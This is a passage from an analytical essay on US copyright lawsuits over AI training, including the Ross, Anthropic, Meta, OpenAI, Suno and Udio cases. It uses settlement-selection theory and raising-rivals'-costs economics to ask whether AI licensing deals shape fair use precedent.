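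That argument works better for retrieval than for training. TVEyes gave its customers the actual broadcasts, just as a chatbot may show readers a close paraphrase of a news story. Training on an article doesn't necessarily give anyone access to it. But if Stein considers training only modestly transformative, the TVEyes ruling would give him a reason to count OpenAI's deals.

On 4 September 2026 the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI on training. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views in a case to which it isn't a party, and urged Stein to find that using copyrighted works to train AI is fair use. The statement may persuade Stein, but it doesn't bind him. It is more favourable to developers than the Copyright Office's 2025 report, in which the Office expected some training to be fair use and some not.

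Ross tried to use the Justice Department's statement in its appeal. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost later that month. A court can accept that training a general-purpose model is usually fair and still rule against a company that trains on a competitor's work to replace it.

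Stein also received 52 amicus briefs (arguments from people and organisations outside the case). Albanese counted 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. In one brief, several publishing groups and the Copyright Clearance Center argue against fair use where licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". The Center, whose photocopying licences helped defeat Texaco, has an interest in courts taking the same approach to AI.

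The evidence on market dilution may matter more to the outcome than the number of briefs on each side. In October Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI argued that the researcher had failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The researcher denies having a conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to strike the study. Unless the plaintiffs have other good evidence of displaced sales, they may need to rely more on lost licence fees.

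The final briefs were due on 6 November 2026, and as of 3 November Stein had not set a date for oral argument. An appeal from his ruling would let the Second Circuit decide whether its rule for transformative uses covers training generative AI.

| Case | Court and date | Outcome | Weight given to licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | District of Delaware, September 2023 | Left fair use to a jury | Undecided; the judge was unsure whether Thomson Reuters intended to license headnotes for training |
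| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | District of Delaware, 11 February 2025 | Not fair use | Counted a potential market for training data, as well as competition with Westlaw |
| Concord v. Anthropic (the music publishers' case) | Northern District of California, March 2025 | Refused a preliminary injunction; did not decide fair use | Declined to assume a right to license training |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Northern District of California, 23 June 2025 | Training was fair use; keeping a pirated library was not | None, even assuming that a market could develop |
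| Kadrey v. Meta | Northern District of California, 25 June 2025 | Fair use on the evidence presented | None, because the use was transformative |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Third Circuit, 29 September 2026 | Not fair use | Accounts differ; competition with Westlaw seems to have been enough |

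## Which disputes settle and which reach judgment

The fair use rulings on Ross, Anthropic and Meta come from three lawsuits. Rights holders had filed 97 suits against AI companies by spring 2026, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, reports eight new ones in November. Many of these will probably settle, and other disputes will never reach court because the developer buys a licence first. If developers tend to settle the disputes they would have won and fight the ones they lose, precedent will favour requiring payment even if most unlicensed training is fair use.

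### Why close cases go to court

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that cases that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. When both sides can see who would win, they save money by settling. They go to trial mainly when the result is hard to predict and each side thinks its own chances are good.

Their model places each dispute on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff would win every case on one side of the standard and lose every case on the other. Both sides know where the standard is, but each makes some error in judging where its own case lies. Suppose *p* is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and *d* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. The case goes to trial if

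*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling and *J* is the amount at stake.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) shows why close cases are more likely to go to trial. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, it puts its chance of winning at 50%. If the defendant's estimate of the facts is one standard deviation more favourable to itself, it puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. That gap of 34 percentage points could easily cause a trial. But if the plaintiff's own estimate is two standard deviations on the losing side, the same disagreement about the facts produces estimates of about 2.2% and 0.1%, and the two sides will almost certainly settle.

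As both sides get better at predicting results, they settle all but the closest cases, and plaintiffs win about half of those whatever the legal standard is. A plaintiff win rate near 50% would then not show whether the law favours plaintiffs.

The model assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake, don't mind risk, and settle whenever some price would suit both. It also assumes that they know the legal standard, which is untrue of fair use in AI training. When nobody knows the standard, some disputes that will later look one-sided can still reach a judge, so close cases may make up a smaller share of the earliest rulings than the model predicts.

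Most of the evidence supports the claim that litigated cases differ from settled ones. Studdert and Mello had experts review files from medical malpractice claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% of claims that didn't, which suggests that defendants settled the cases they deserved to lose. Klerman studied a period in the thirteenth century when judges began to take jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Klerman and Lee report that juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones. That is hard to reconcile with their later remark that plaintiffs in this study had a low win rate at trial, but the two groups clearly differed.

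There is at least one exception. Helland, Klerman and Lee used confidential statements from New York City lawyers that recorded both settlements and trial awards. The average settlement almost exactly matched the average trial award, after allowing for the cases that plaintiffs lost.

The 50% prediction has done worse. Nearly all studies that simply check whether plaintiffs win half their trials find that they don't. There is some support for Priest and Klein's model. Waldfogel found plaintiff win rates close to 50% where trials were rare, and Chang and Hubbard (2021) found "strongly suggestive evidence" for the model in about half a million observations from Taiwan. *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (Siegelman and Waldfogel, 1999) found that the model fitted four of six types of case. Priest and Klein also overestimated how many American disputes settle. They inferred a settlement rate of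 99% from a trial rate of 1%, but judges also decide many cases on motions, as they did in all three AI cases. A better estimate is about two-thirds.

### Fighting for a rule

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, focused more on who the parties are than on how close the case is. He distinguished "one-shotters", such as accident victims, who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurance companies, which expect many similar disputes, have a small stake in each one, and can plan for the long run.

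A one-shotter wants money and doesn't need a favorable precedent. A repeat player can settle cases that seem likely to produce an unfavorable rule and fight those that seem likely to produce a favorable one. Galanter therefore expected precedents to favor repeat players, even if judges are impartial.

Macaulay studied disputes under a law that protected car dealers against unfair treatment by manufacturers. A manufacturer could spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its dealings with every other dealer. He found that manufacturers settled when the facts favoured the dealer and fought when they didn't. The dealers mostly wanted money, so the courts heard a series of cases whose facts favoured the manufacturers.

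Galanter called his essay speculative and didn't think selection was the main influence on the law. Parties seldom disagree about what the rule is, and a company's lawyers may fight a hopeless case because settling would make them look bad.

Research since then has largely confirmed that repeat players win more often, according to the review *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*. This supports Galanter's theory of precedent less than it seems to, since a large company may win because it has better lawyers or better cases. His own figures on the US government illustrate the problem. The government took only a tenth of its eligible defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. But it won about 70% of the appeals it brought, hardly more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. It stood out more in the appeals its opponents brought, winning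 56% when respondents generally won about a third.

### When the rule matters more to one side

Both theories predict that the side with more at stake in the rule will win more of the cases that reach judgment.

In the earlier example, the publisher has a $100 million claim. If each side would spend $10 million on lawyers and the publisher thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, it will settle for $40 million or more. If the developer would lose only the $100 million, it will prefer fighting in court to paying $40 million only if it puts the publisher's chance below 30%. If losing would also cost the developer $200 million in other cases, that threshold falls to 10%. A defendant that fights only when it is this confident should win more than half the time.

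The evidence for this prediction is thin. Kessler and colleagues found that plaintiffs' win rate at trial was 3.8% lower when the defendant had more at stake, but the result was only borderline significant. Unequal information could also explain such a pattern, because a defendant that knows more than the plaintiff about what it did will tend to settle when it is liable and go to trial when it isn't. An AI developer usually knows much more than a rights holder about what it copied, at least until a court orders it to hand over its records.

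Galanter's theory adds that a repeat player also gains from winning. Suppose a loss would add $350 million to the developer's expected losses in other cases, and a win would remove $150 million. If both sides agree on the publisher's chance of winning, the result depends on how high it is:

- at 10%, the developer would turn down even a free settlement, because it wants the ruling;
- at 50%, it would pay up to $160 million to avoid a ruling, far more than the publisher's minimum of $40 million.

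Above 26%, some settlement price is acceptable to both sides, but below it the case goes to court even though they agree on the odds.

Galanter assumed that settlements have no value as precedent, though he recognised that this is less true when lawyers share news of them. In fair use cases, a settlement that includes a licence can become evidence of a licensing market. If that evidence would cost the developer $50 million in its other cases, the dividing line rises to 36%. A developer with many other suits should therefore prefer to settle without a licence.

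A single rights holder usually has less at stake in the rule than a large developer does, so both theories suggest that precedents should favour developers. The argument about licensing assumes that they will favour rights holders. It could still be right if large developers pay to settle and leave poorly funded ones to defend fair use, or if the rights holder is the repeat player. Universal Music expects many more disputes with AI companies, and a large publisher may too. If such a company stands to gain as much from a favourable rule as the developer stands to lose, neither has the advantage, and disagreement about the odds again determines whether they go to court.

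### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Three authors brought the lawsuit against Anthropic that led to the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its pirated library was not, and then allowed the three to sue over the pirated books on behalf of a class. Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* (2025) quotes his class definition, which covered books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections, provided they had an ISBN or Amazon number and the owner had registered the copyright in time.

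Certifying the class greatly increased the potential damages. AP (2026) reported that the final list contained more than 482,000 books. Statutory damages would have come to at least $362 million at $750 a book, and as much as $72 billion if a jury had found the infringement wilful and awarded the maximum for every book. A trial on damages was due to start in December 2025.

At the end of August, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees and other costs. That is four times the usual statutory minimum. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September and later retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), she rejected complaints that the sum was too small, calling them unrealistic about the risks of a trial. She awarded the authors'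 lawyers just over $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

The settlement does not license anything. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) explains that it releases only claims over the listed books and over conduct before 25 August 2025, and that authors can still sue over what Claude writes. Anthropic could manage without a licence because Alsup's ruling let it buy printed books and scan them. The Copyright Alliance's *Top 5 Things You Need to Know* presents the deal as a reason for AI companies to move to licensing, but the $3,000 compensates for past piracy and would be a poor guide to what permission to train should cost.

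The settlement also ended the authors' chance to ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to overturn Alsup's ruling on training. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that the existing appeal comes from two law firms that were left out of the fee award. Some authors and publishers opted out of the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately. One of those cases could eventually bring the training question to the Ninth Circuit, but only after a new ruling by a district judge. Anthropic's deputy general counsel said that Alsup's view of training "remains the law today", but the ruling does not bind any other court.

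Both theories can explain the settlement. Once Alsup had ruled on the pirated library, the two sides had little left to disagree about except the damages, which is when Priest and Klein would expect a case to settle. Anthropic also kept a helpful ruling, avoided an appeal that might have reversed it, and created no new licence for other plaintiffs to cite, as Galanter's repeat player would want. But the threat of damages in the tens of billions would probably have been enough by itself to make Anthropic settle, since few companies would take that risk for the sake of a precedent.

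### The record labels, Suno and Udio

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record companies, sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 (ArtistDirect, *AI Music Platforms Suno and Udio Face Major Copyright Lawsuits*, 2026), and Warner settled with both start-ups the following month. Unlike Anthropic's settlement, these led to licensing deals. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Suno was training on licensed music under its agreement with Warner. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over the settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

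Sony is now the only major label without a Udio deal. It sued Udio again in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). According to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*, Sony filed the new suit, which covers 30,000 tracks, after the court refused to let it expand the original one.

Universal and Sony are also still suing Suno over 560 recordings. In September 2026 they filed a second suit over 60,202 more, after the judge said the extra recordings belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). If every recording qualified for statutory damages, the new suit would raise the maximum Suno could owe from $84 million to more than $9 billion, and the usual minimum from $420,000 to about $46 million.

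Suno wants the court to pause the labels' larger, second suit until Judge F. Dennis Saylor rules on fair use in the first. It argues that his ruling may also settle whether the labels can rely on market dilution and whether the law protects the "rolling cipher" that YouTube uses to scramble its files. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives 22 June 2027 as the deadline for motions that could decide the first case, so a ruling on fair use is unlikely before the second half of that year.

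These disputes ended in licences, and Anthropic's didn't, probably because so few companies control the rights to commercial music. But each deal gives the labels that haven't settled more evidence of a market for such licences. Sony can now cite Universal's and Warner's deals with Udio, which cover the same permission that Udio didn't buy from Sony.

### Do weak defendants make the law?

Ross is the best example of a weak defendant whose case set precedent for everyone else. It stopped operating in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it, yet its case produced the first appellate ruling on fair use in AI training. A defunct company has no other lawsuits that a bad precedent could hurt, so it has no reason to settle just because the facts are bad. Thomson Reuters still sells Westlaw and had a strong reason to want a rule against copying its headnotes, which makes the rights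 holder the repeat player in Galanter's theory.

However, Ross's lack of money was not why it lost, since a rich company that copied a competitor's work to build a rival product might well have lost too. The timing was partly luck. Judge Bibas let Ross appeal early because he thought the legal questions were hard, which suggests the case was close, the kind Priest and Klein expected to reach court.

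Large developers have also fought cases for years. Meta litigated against 13 authors until the court ruled on fair use. If each author had owned 20 eligible books, the maximum statutory damages would have been $39 million, much less than the $100 million that Meta had discussed spending on licences. Like the car manufacturers, Meta had reason to spend more on lawyers than the claims were worth, because a win would help it against other authors. OpenAI's licences reduce the number of potential plaintiffs, but the company still defends fair use in court.

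The table sorts the main American disputes by outcome and by the size of the defendant. It treats each record label's dispute with each start-up separately.

| Outcome | Large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Settled with a licence | None | Universal v. Udio; Warner v. Udio; Warner v. Suno |
| Settled without a licence | Bartz v. Anthropic, after a ruling that training was fair use | None |
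| Decided on fair use | Kadrey v. Meta, for the developer | Thomson Reuters v. Ross, against the developer |
| Pending | Authors and news publishers v. OpenAI and Microsoft; opt-out suits v. Anthropic | Universal v. Suno; Sony v. Suno; Sony v. Udio |

The two large developers won their rulings on training, and the start-up lost. So far, the claim that weak defendants make the law holds only for binding precedent, and it rests on one case. Start-ups also do not always settle. Suno is still contesting the American suits, and *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that it lost a case in Europe against GEMA, a German body that collects royalties for songwriters. Suno could not rely on fair use there, so the ruling has little bearing on the American question.

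### The evidence a real test would need

The large developers won both of their fair use rulings on training, and the start-up lost the third. If each ruling had been a coin toss, this combination of results would have come up one time in eight, which is much too often to rule out chance.

Testing whether large developers win fair use cases more often than start-ups would take many more rulings. If the true win rates were 70% and 50%, a researcher would need about 93 rulings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That total of 186 is almost twice the number of suits filed by spring 2026. The cases also aren't independent. The same court decided the Anthropic and Meta cases in the same week, and the same three labels account for every music dispute in the table.

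A count made in 2026 also can't show how the longest cases will end, because they are still pending. Quick settlements and early losses enter the record first, while a well-funded defendant can keep a case going for years.

Even a complete list of judgments would not reveal a selection effect, because detecting one also requires information about the disputes that settled. Most settlement terms are secret, and a licence bought before anyone sues leaves no court record. Jia and colleagues suggest that the four deals they marked as tied to litigation were hedges against a court ruling, but their list does not measure how strong the claims were.

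A better study could copy the design of the one on medical malpractice. Experts who didn't know how each dispute ended would rate the strength of the fair use defence, using details such as how the developer got the works and whether its product competes with them. Researchers could then check whether settled disputes had stronger defences than those that reached judgment, and whether any difference depended on the developer's size or on how many other suits it faced. They would need complaints, demand letters and settlement terms from both groups. The New York City study had confidential records of this kind, and a court or regulator could collect similar ones for AI cases without publishing the prices.

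Appeals would be easier to study because they are public. If large developers litigate to shape precedent, they are likely to appeal only the defeats they have a good chance of reversing, and to settle the others before an appeals court can rule. Small developers with no other suits are likely to be less selective. So far there have been too few defeats to test this.

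## Paying in order to raise rivals' costs

A large developer that buys a licence may weaken its competitors' fair use defence. So far this has been a side effect, usually an unwelcome one, because the developer weakens its own defence too. Lemley and Noti-Victor argue that weakening competitors' defences may also be part of the reason to buy. If a rule requiring payment would hurt start-ups more than it hurts OpenAI, OpenAI might gain by helping to establish it.

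### How the strategy works

In the strategy economists call raising rivals' costs, a company makes its competitors' inputs more expensive. It comes out ahead if it gains more from weaker competition than the strategy costs it. In 1968 Oliver Williamson described an early example from American mining. An industry-wide wage contract raised every company's costs, but it raised them most for small companies, which relied more on labour and less on machinery.

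Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, turned the idea into what Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, describe as its first formal model. One dominant firm sets the price, and many small rivals each produce until another unit would cost them more than that price. If the rivals' costs rise, they produce less, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm. It can then raise its price without losing sales. The strategy is sure to pay if

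Δ*AC* < Δ*MC* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *r*))

where Δ*AC* is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, Δ*MC* is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), *s* is the dominant firm's market share, *e* measures how strongly customers respond to price, and *r* measures how strongly rivals do. The right-hand side is the price increase that the dominant firm can impose while selling as much as before.

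Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, *e* is 1 and *r* is 2. If its rivals' marginal cost rises by $9, it can raise its price by $4, so the strategy is profitable if its own average cost rises by less than $4. With 90% of the market, it could raise its price by only $1.50, because such small rivals have little influence on the price. A firm that already has nearly all of the market therefore gains little from raising the costs of its few small rivals, unless it expects one of them to grow.

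The model also fits some AI licences better than others. A flat fee for permission to train is a fixed cost. It doesn't change what a rival spends on answering one more question, so a rival already in the market has no reason to raise its price. Such a fee can help the incumbent only by making rivals leave or discouraging new ones from entering. A fee that depends on usage, like the one Amazon pays the British publisher Reach, is closer to the costs in the model.

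### Predatory pricing, exclusive dealing and compromise

In predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss until its rivals leave, then raises its price. It usually loses money faster than its smaller rivals because it sells more, and it can't be sure of recovering its losses. Salop and Scheffman thought that raising rivals' costs was a more credible threat because it can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves. It can also be very cheap. For example, a compulsory product standard might exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

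AI licences lack some of these advantages. A developer that buys a licence pays now, but its competitors' costs rise only if a court later decides that they must pay too. In that respect, buying a licence in order to raise rivals' costs is as speculative as predatory pricing.

Exclusive dealing can also raise rivals' costs, but directly, by stopping a supplier from serving them. In 1914 the aluminium company Alcoa allegedly had contracts with electric utilities that required them to withhold power from competing producers. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, Alcoa didn't buy electricity from those utilities. A publisher that grants OpenAI a non-exclusive licence can still sell the same rights to a start-up. Shishene Jing, writing in ProMarket, considers exclusive licences the more durable threat to competition, because they would shut rivals out however courts ruled on fair use.

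In anticompetitive acquiescence, a company gives in to a claim partly because doing so will harm its competitors. In an ordinary compromise, the two sides settle to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, and any effect on their competitors doesn't influence whether they settle or at what price.

Some of Lemley and Noti-Victor's examples fall between the two. Lemley, who has litigated patent cases for more than 30 years, says that defendants quite often find evidence that would invalidate a patent and then settle quietly instead of using it. A company that defeats a bad patent pays all the legal costs, while its competitors share the benefit. If it settles, they still have to buy a licence or find the evidence themselves. Similarly, if OpenAI won a fair use case, it would have paid for the lawyers, but any start-up could cite the ruling. A developer therefore has some reason to prefer private licences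 to a public victory, even if it has no plan to harm anyone.

### The argument about AI licences

Lemley and Noti-Victor reach their conclusion about AI in six steps:

1. Developers depend on fair use.
2. Courts increasingly count lost licence fees against fair use if a licensing market exists or is developing.
3. Developers are creating such a market, largely through deals with owners who haven't sued them.
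4. Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain these deals.
5. A licensing market burdens newcomers more than it burdens established developers like OpenAI.
6. A large developer may therefore benefit from paying, because its competitors suffer more.

The second step is legally the weakest. In a shorter essay, *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing* (2025), Lemley and Noti-Victor say that developers won the first two rulings on generative AI partly because no licensing market existed. But both judges disregarded the lost licensing fees without deciding whether such a market existed.

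The fifth step is more plausible, at least in what it claims about the size of the burden. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) points out that, besides paying the fees, a developer needs specialised staff to negotiate large content agreements, audit them and build the content into its systems. These costs don't shrink in proportion to the size of the company. Lemley and Noti-Victor add that a newcomer could refuse to pay and rely on fair use, but each new licence would make this riskier. An incumbent might therefore benefit even if no start-up ever bought a licence, provided investors demanded higher returns for taking that risk.

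The last step doesn't follow from the others. They show that a large developer could gain from a rule requiring payment, but not that it signed a licence to bring about such a rule. Lemley and Noti-Victor accept this, writing that because the law is uncertain, it is "hard to attribute anticompetitive intent to the licensing deals", even if the deals harm competition. Harm to competitors might be the whole purpose of a deal, a reason to pay a little more for it, or a welcome side effect of a deal the developer would have signed on the same terms anyway.

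Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in pending copyright cases. Noti-Victor reports no conflicts of interest. Lemley's clients would benefit if courts stopped counting licences against fair use, as he and Noti-Victor recommend. However, the suggestion that large developers may be harming competition is unflattering to companies like Anthropic.

### How much weaker competition must be worth

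In the earlier bargaining example, the licence would save the developer $40 million on the publisher's lawsuit but cost it an expected $50 million in its other cases, so it would refuse the licence even for free. Now suppose that weaker entry by new competitors is worth $60 million to the developer. As with a news feed worth $60 million, a deal becomes possible at any price from $20 million to $50 million. A benefit of $30 million would be just enough to make a deal possible. Someone who sees the developer pay $35 million can't tell whether it wanted the feed, weaker competition or both.

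The benefit also has to be larger than it first appears, because the licence hinders new entrants only by changing what courts are likely to decide. In the example, the licence raises the developer's chance of losing $5 billion of other claims by one percentage point. If it raises the chance of a general rule requiring payment by the same amount, an expected benefit of $60 million implies that weaker competition under the rule would be worth $6 billion to the developer. That is more than the $5 billion it would lose in its own cases, so it would be better off losing and would have no reason to pay lawyers to win.

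A smaller benefit avoids this contradiction. If the rule were worth $4 billion in weaker competition, the licence's expected benefit would be $40 million. The developer could pay up to $30 million for it and would still be $1 billion better off winning its cases than losing them. A company can buy licences partly to burden its rivals while sincerely fighting for fair use, but in this example only if the rule is worth between $3 billion and $5 billion to it. Any fees the developer itself would have to pay under the rule reduce that value.

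The developer would do best if courts excused its past copying because no licensing market existed at the time, but required payment for later training. It would then avoid most of the $5 billion, while newcomers would have to pay for everything. But it would still need licences for its own new models, and large developers train new models often.

A developer that pays for a licence also wouldn't keep the whole benefit of reduced entry. Salop and Scheffman assume one dominant firm, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others compete with each other. If five large developers shared the benefit equally, it would have to total $150 million for the one that paid to receive the $30 million it needs, so each would prefer that another developer pay.

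### Drug companies that paid rivals to stay out

The best-known settlements that harmed competition come from the American drug industry. A company that wants to sell a cheap generic copy of a drug can challenge its patent before it expires. If the challenge succeeds, the price falls and the patent owner loses its monopoly profit. For years, some patent owners avoided this by paying the challenger to drop the challenge and stay off the market until an agreed date. Lawyers call these deals reverse payments because the patent owner, which brought the lawsuit, pays the company it sued.

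The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). Solvay, which owned a patent on the testosterone gel AndroGel, settled with several generic drug makers in 2006. Actavis agreed to keep its version off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years, and two other companies a total of $72 million. The companies said that Solvay was paying for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, replied that the services had little value and that Solvay was really paying for delay.

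The Court used an example to explain why both sides might prefer such a deal to a trial. In the example, a patent brings its owner an extra $50 million a year and has ten years left. If a court strikes it down, the owner loses $500 million, most of which goes to consumers through lower prices. If the owner instead pays the challenger to stay out, the two companies can divide the $500 million, and consumers keep paying the higher prices.

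A drug patent owner that pays off the first company to challenge its patent removes its most dangerous competitor. The first challenger can win 180 days as the only generic seller, which may be worth several hundred million dollars. Later challengers have less to gain, and if the patent owner sues them they must usually wait about 30 months for approval, so paying the first does not necessarily invite others.

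Whether the AndroGel settlement delayed competition depends on who would have won the lawsuit. Hemphill and Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust and Trademark Settlements*, recommend comparing a settlement with the expected result of litigation. Solvay's patent had about 14.4 years left, and Actavis agreed to stay out for nine of them. If Solvay had a 50% chance of winning, going to court would have kept Actavis out for 7.2 years on average, ignoring the length of the lawsuit. The settlement would then have delayed cheaper AndroGel by almost two years. It would have brought competition forward only if Solvay's chance of winning was above about 62%.

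The U.S. Supreme Court also noted studies, cited by the FTC, that associated reverse payments with profits above the competitive level. Those studies suggest that the companies had the power to keep prices high, but an association doesn't show how much the settlements themselves added. More direct evidence on prices comes from another kind of agreement. In a 2019 study cited by Hemphill and Hovenkamp, the Dutch competition authority found higher hotel prices where agreements restricted who could bid for online ads tied to a hotel's name.

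AI licences resemble reverse payments in one way. A generic drug company that accepts a reverse payment gives up a legal argument that would have helped every competitor if it had succeeded. A developer that buys a licence instead of testing fair use in court does something similar, though most large developers are also testing fair use in other cases.

AI licences differ from reverse payments on the most important point, because no one is paying a competitor to stay out of the market. OpenAI still sells ChatGPT after signing with News Corp, and the money moves in the usual direction, from the company accused of copying to the copyright owner. In an AI equivalent of the AndroGel deal, a publisher would pay OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished reverse payments from settlements in which the accused company pays. If one company claims $100 million from another and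 accepts $40 million, the payment alone is no reason to suspect an antitrust violation.

### The Google Books settlement

Before Google won its book-scanning case, it tried to settle. As Lemley and Noti-Victor describe the proposed deal, Google would have paid for the books it had scanned and shared future revenue with copyright owners through a new registry. In return, it could have kept scanning, sold electronic books and shown readers up to 20% of each book for free.

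The settlement needed a judge's approval because the case was a class action. Opponents warned that it would let Google dominate book search and electronic book sales, and that no one else would have comparable access to out-of-print books. In 2011 a federal judge in New York rejected the settlement, mainly because of the many objections and the risk of changing copyright law without Congress. The judge also shared some of the concerns about competition. Legal scholars disagreed about how serious those concerns were. Lemley defended the settlement as Google's lawyer at the time.

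The Google Books case shows that a large company may offer to pay for something the law turns out to allow for free. If the judge had approved the settlement, there would have been no 2015 ruling for Google, and AI developers would not have their most useful precedent. Other companies that wanted to scan books would have had to negotiate with publishers or go to court, where the publishers could have pointed out that Google was paying.

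Lemley and Noti-Victor aren't consistent about Google's motive. They first say that Google was probably thinking about consolidating its power, and later that it may not have wanted to hurt its rivals. Google did have an innocent reason to settle, since losing could have cost it tens of billions of dollars.

An AI licence gives the buyer much less than the Google Books settlement would have given Google. A class action can bind copyright owners who never took part, including those who cannot be found. Google would therefore have gained rights to millions of books at once, which a competitor could not have matched by signing contracts with individual publishers. OpenAI's licence from News Corp covers only what News Corp can license, and News Corp has since made a deal with Meta. The closest AI equivalent would be a class settlement that licensed books for training, but Anthropic's settlement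 included no such licence.

Events after 2011 give the theory only limited support. The failed settlement suggested that a licensing scheme for book search was practical, but the appeals court still ruled for Google in 2015. Lemley and Noti-Victor acknowledge that much of the competition they would have expected from that ruling never appeared, partly because Google still dominated general search. The ruling did help organisations such as the Internet Archive collect other material and make it searchable. But free access to data may not be enough to attract new competitors if the incumbent has other advantages.

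### Royalties for streaming and online radio

Music streaming services made payments that the law might not have required, and those payments later became compulsory. A songwriter has separate rights over performing a song and copying it. Streaming a song is a performance, so the services clearly owed performance royalties. But streaming also creates temporary copies on servers and devices, and courts disagreed about whether those copies infringed.

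Some services reportedly began to pay for copying as early as 2001. By 2008 they accepted in official royalty-rate proceedings that they had to pay, although the judges noted that the law was unsettled. Only Spotify publicly questioned the practice, after songwriters and music publishers sued it in 2016 and 2017. Others in the industry were furious, and Spotify soon dropped the argument. Congress then required payment in the Music Modernization Act of 2018.

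Lemley and Noti-Victor suspect that the double royalty helped large services. Apple, Google and Amazon could easily afford it, and few new services have succeeded in the past decade. The history shows how a voluntary payment can come to seem normal and then become law, but it is much weaker evidence that the payment kept competitors out.

Streaming services may not have paid more overall, because officials sometimes set a combined rate to cover both kinds of royalty. Lemley and Noti-Victor admit that the effect on total payments is hard to gauge, but say that the second royalty made entering the market more complicated and risky. The 2018 law also gave the services something in return, including protection when they streamed songs whose owners they couldn't find. Spotify became the largest service without the backing of a big technology company, when services were already paying both royalties.

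A new streaming service can also get the right to copy a song at an official rate, even if the owner would prefer to refuse, because that right comes under a compulsory licence. AI start-ups have no such licence, so a publisher can turn them away, as Thomson Reuters did with Ross. A similar duty to pay could therefore be a greater obstacle in AI, where a start-up might find nobody willing to sell it a licence.

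An earlier episode in online radio comes closer to what Lemley and Noti-Victor suspect in AI. Officials had to set the royalty stations would pay for recordings, based on what a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. They rejected most of the licences the record companies offered as evidence, because the companies had arranged them to influence the rate. They trusted only one, between Yahoo and the industry's trade association. Mark Cuban, who had worked on it at Yahoo, later said it was "designed so that there would be less competition". Small stations could survive only by paying a percentage of their revenue, and the deal didn't allow for that. The resulting rate was so unworkable for them that Congress suspended it in 2002.

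In this case, a large buyer's contract became evidence against small buyers, and someone involved said this was the intention. But the officials needed an existing price to copy, so a single deal could determine what every station paid. By contrast, a judge weighing fair use doesn't have to set a price, and can disregard licences altogether if the use is transformative enough.

### Do developers behave as if this were the plan?

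No document made public so far shows an AI developer buying a licence in order to burden its rivals. The closest thing to an internal statement about strategy is the warning in a Meta document that a licence for even one book would undermine the company's fair use defence. That warning concerns the danger licences pose to Meta rather than their use against rivals.

The absence of documents showing this motive is only modest evidence against the theory, because most contracts are secret and lawyers would advise a client not to put the motive in writing. Developers' conduct may be better evidence. The table compares how a merely cautious developer and one hoping to raise its rivals' costs would tend to act.

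| | Cautious developer | Developer hoping to raise rivals' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Pays no more than the data, access and legal protection are worth | Pays a premium |
| Publicity | Keeps a training licence quiet and denies that it needed one | Announces it and makes no such denial |
| Rights bought | Buys data it lacks, or permission for legally risky uses | Buys permission to train even on work it already has |
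| Timing | Buys when it needs data or faces a claim | Buys after training its own models, before rivals train theirs |
| Argument in court | Licensing markets should never count against training | No market existed when it trained |

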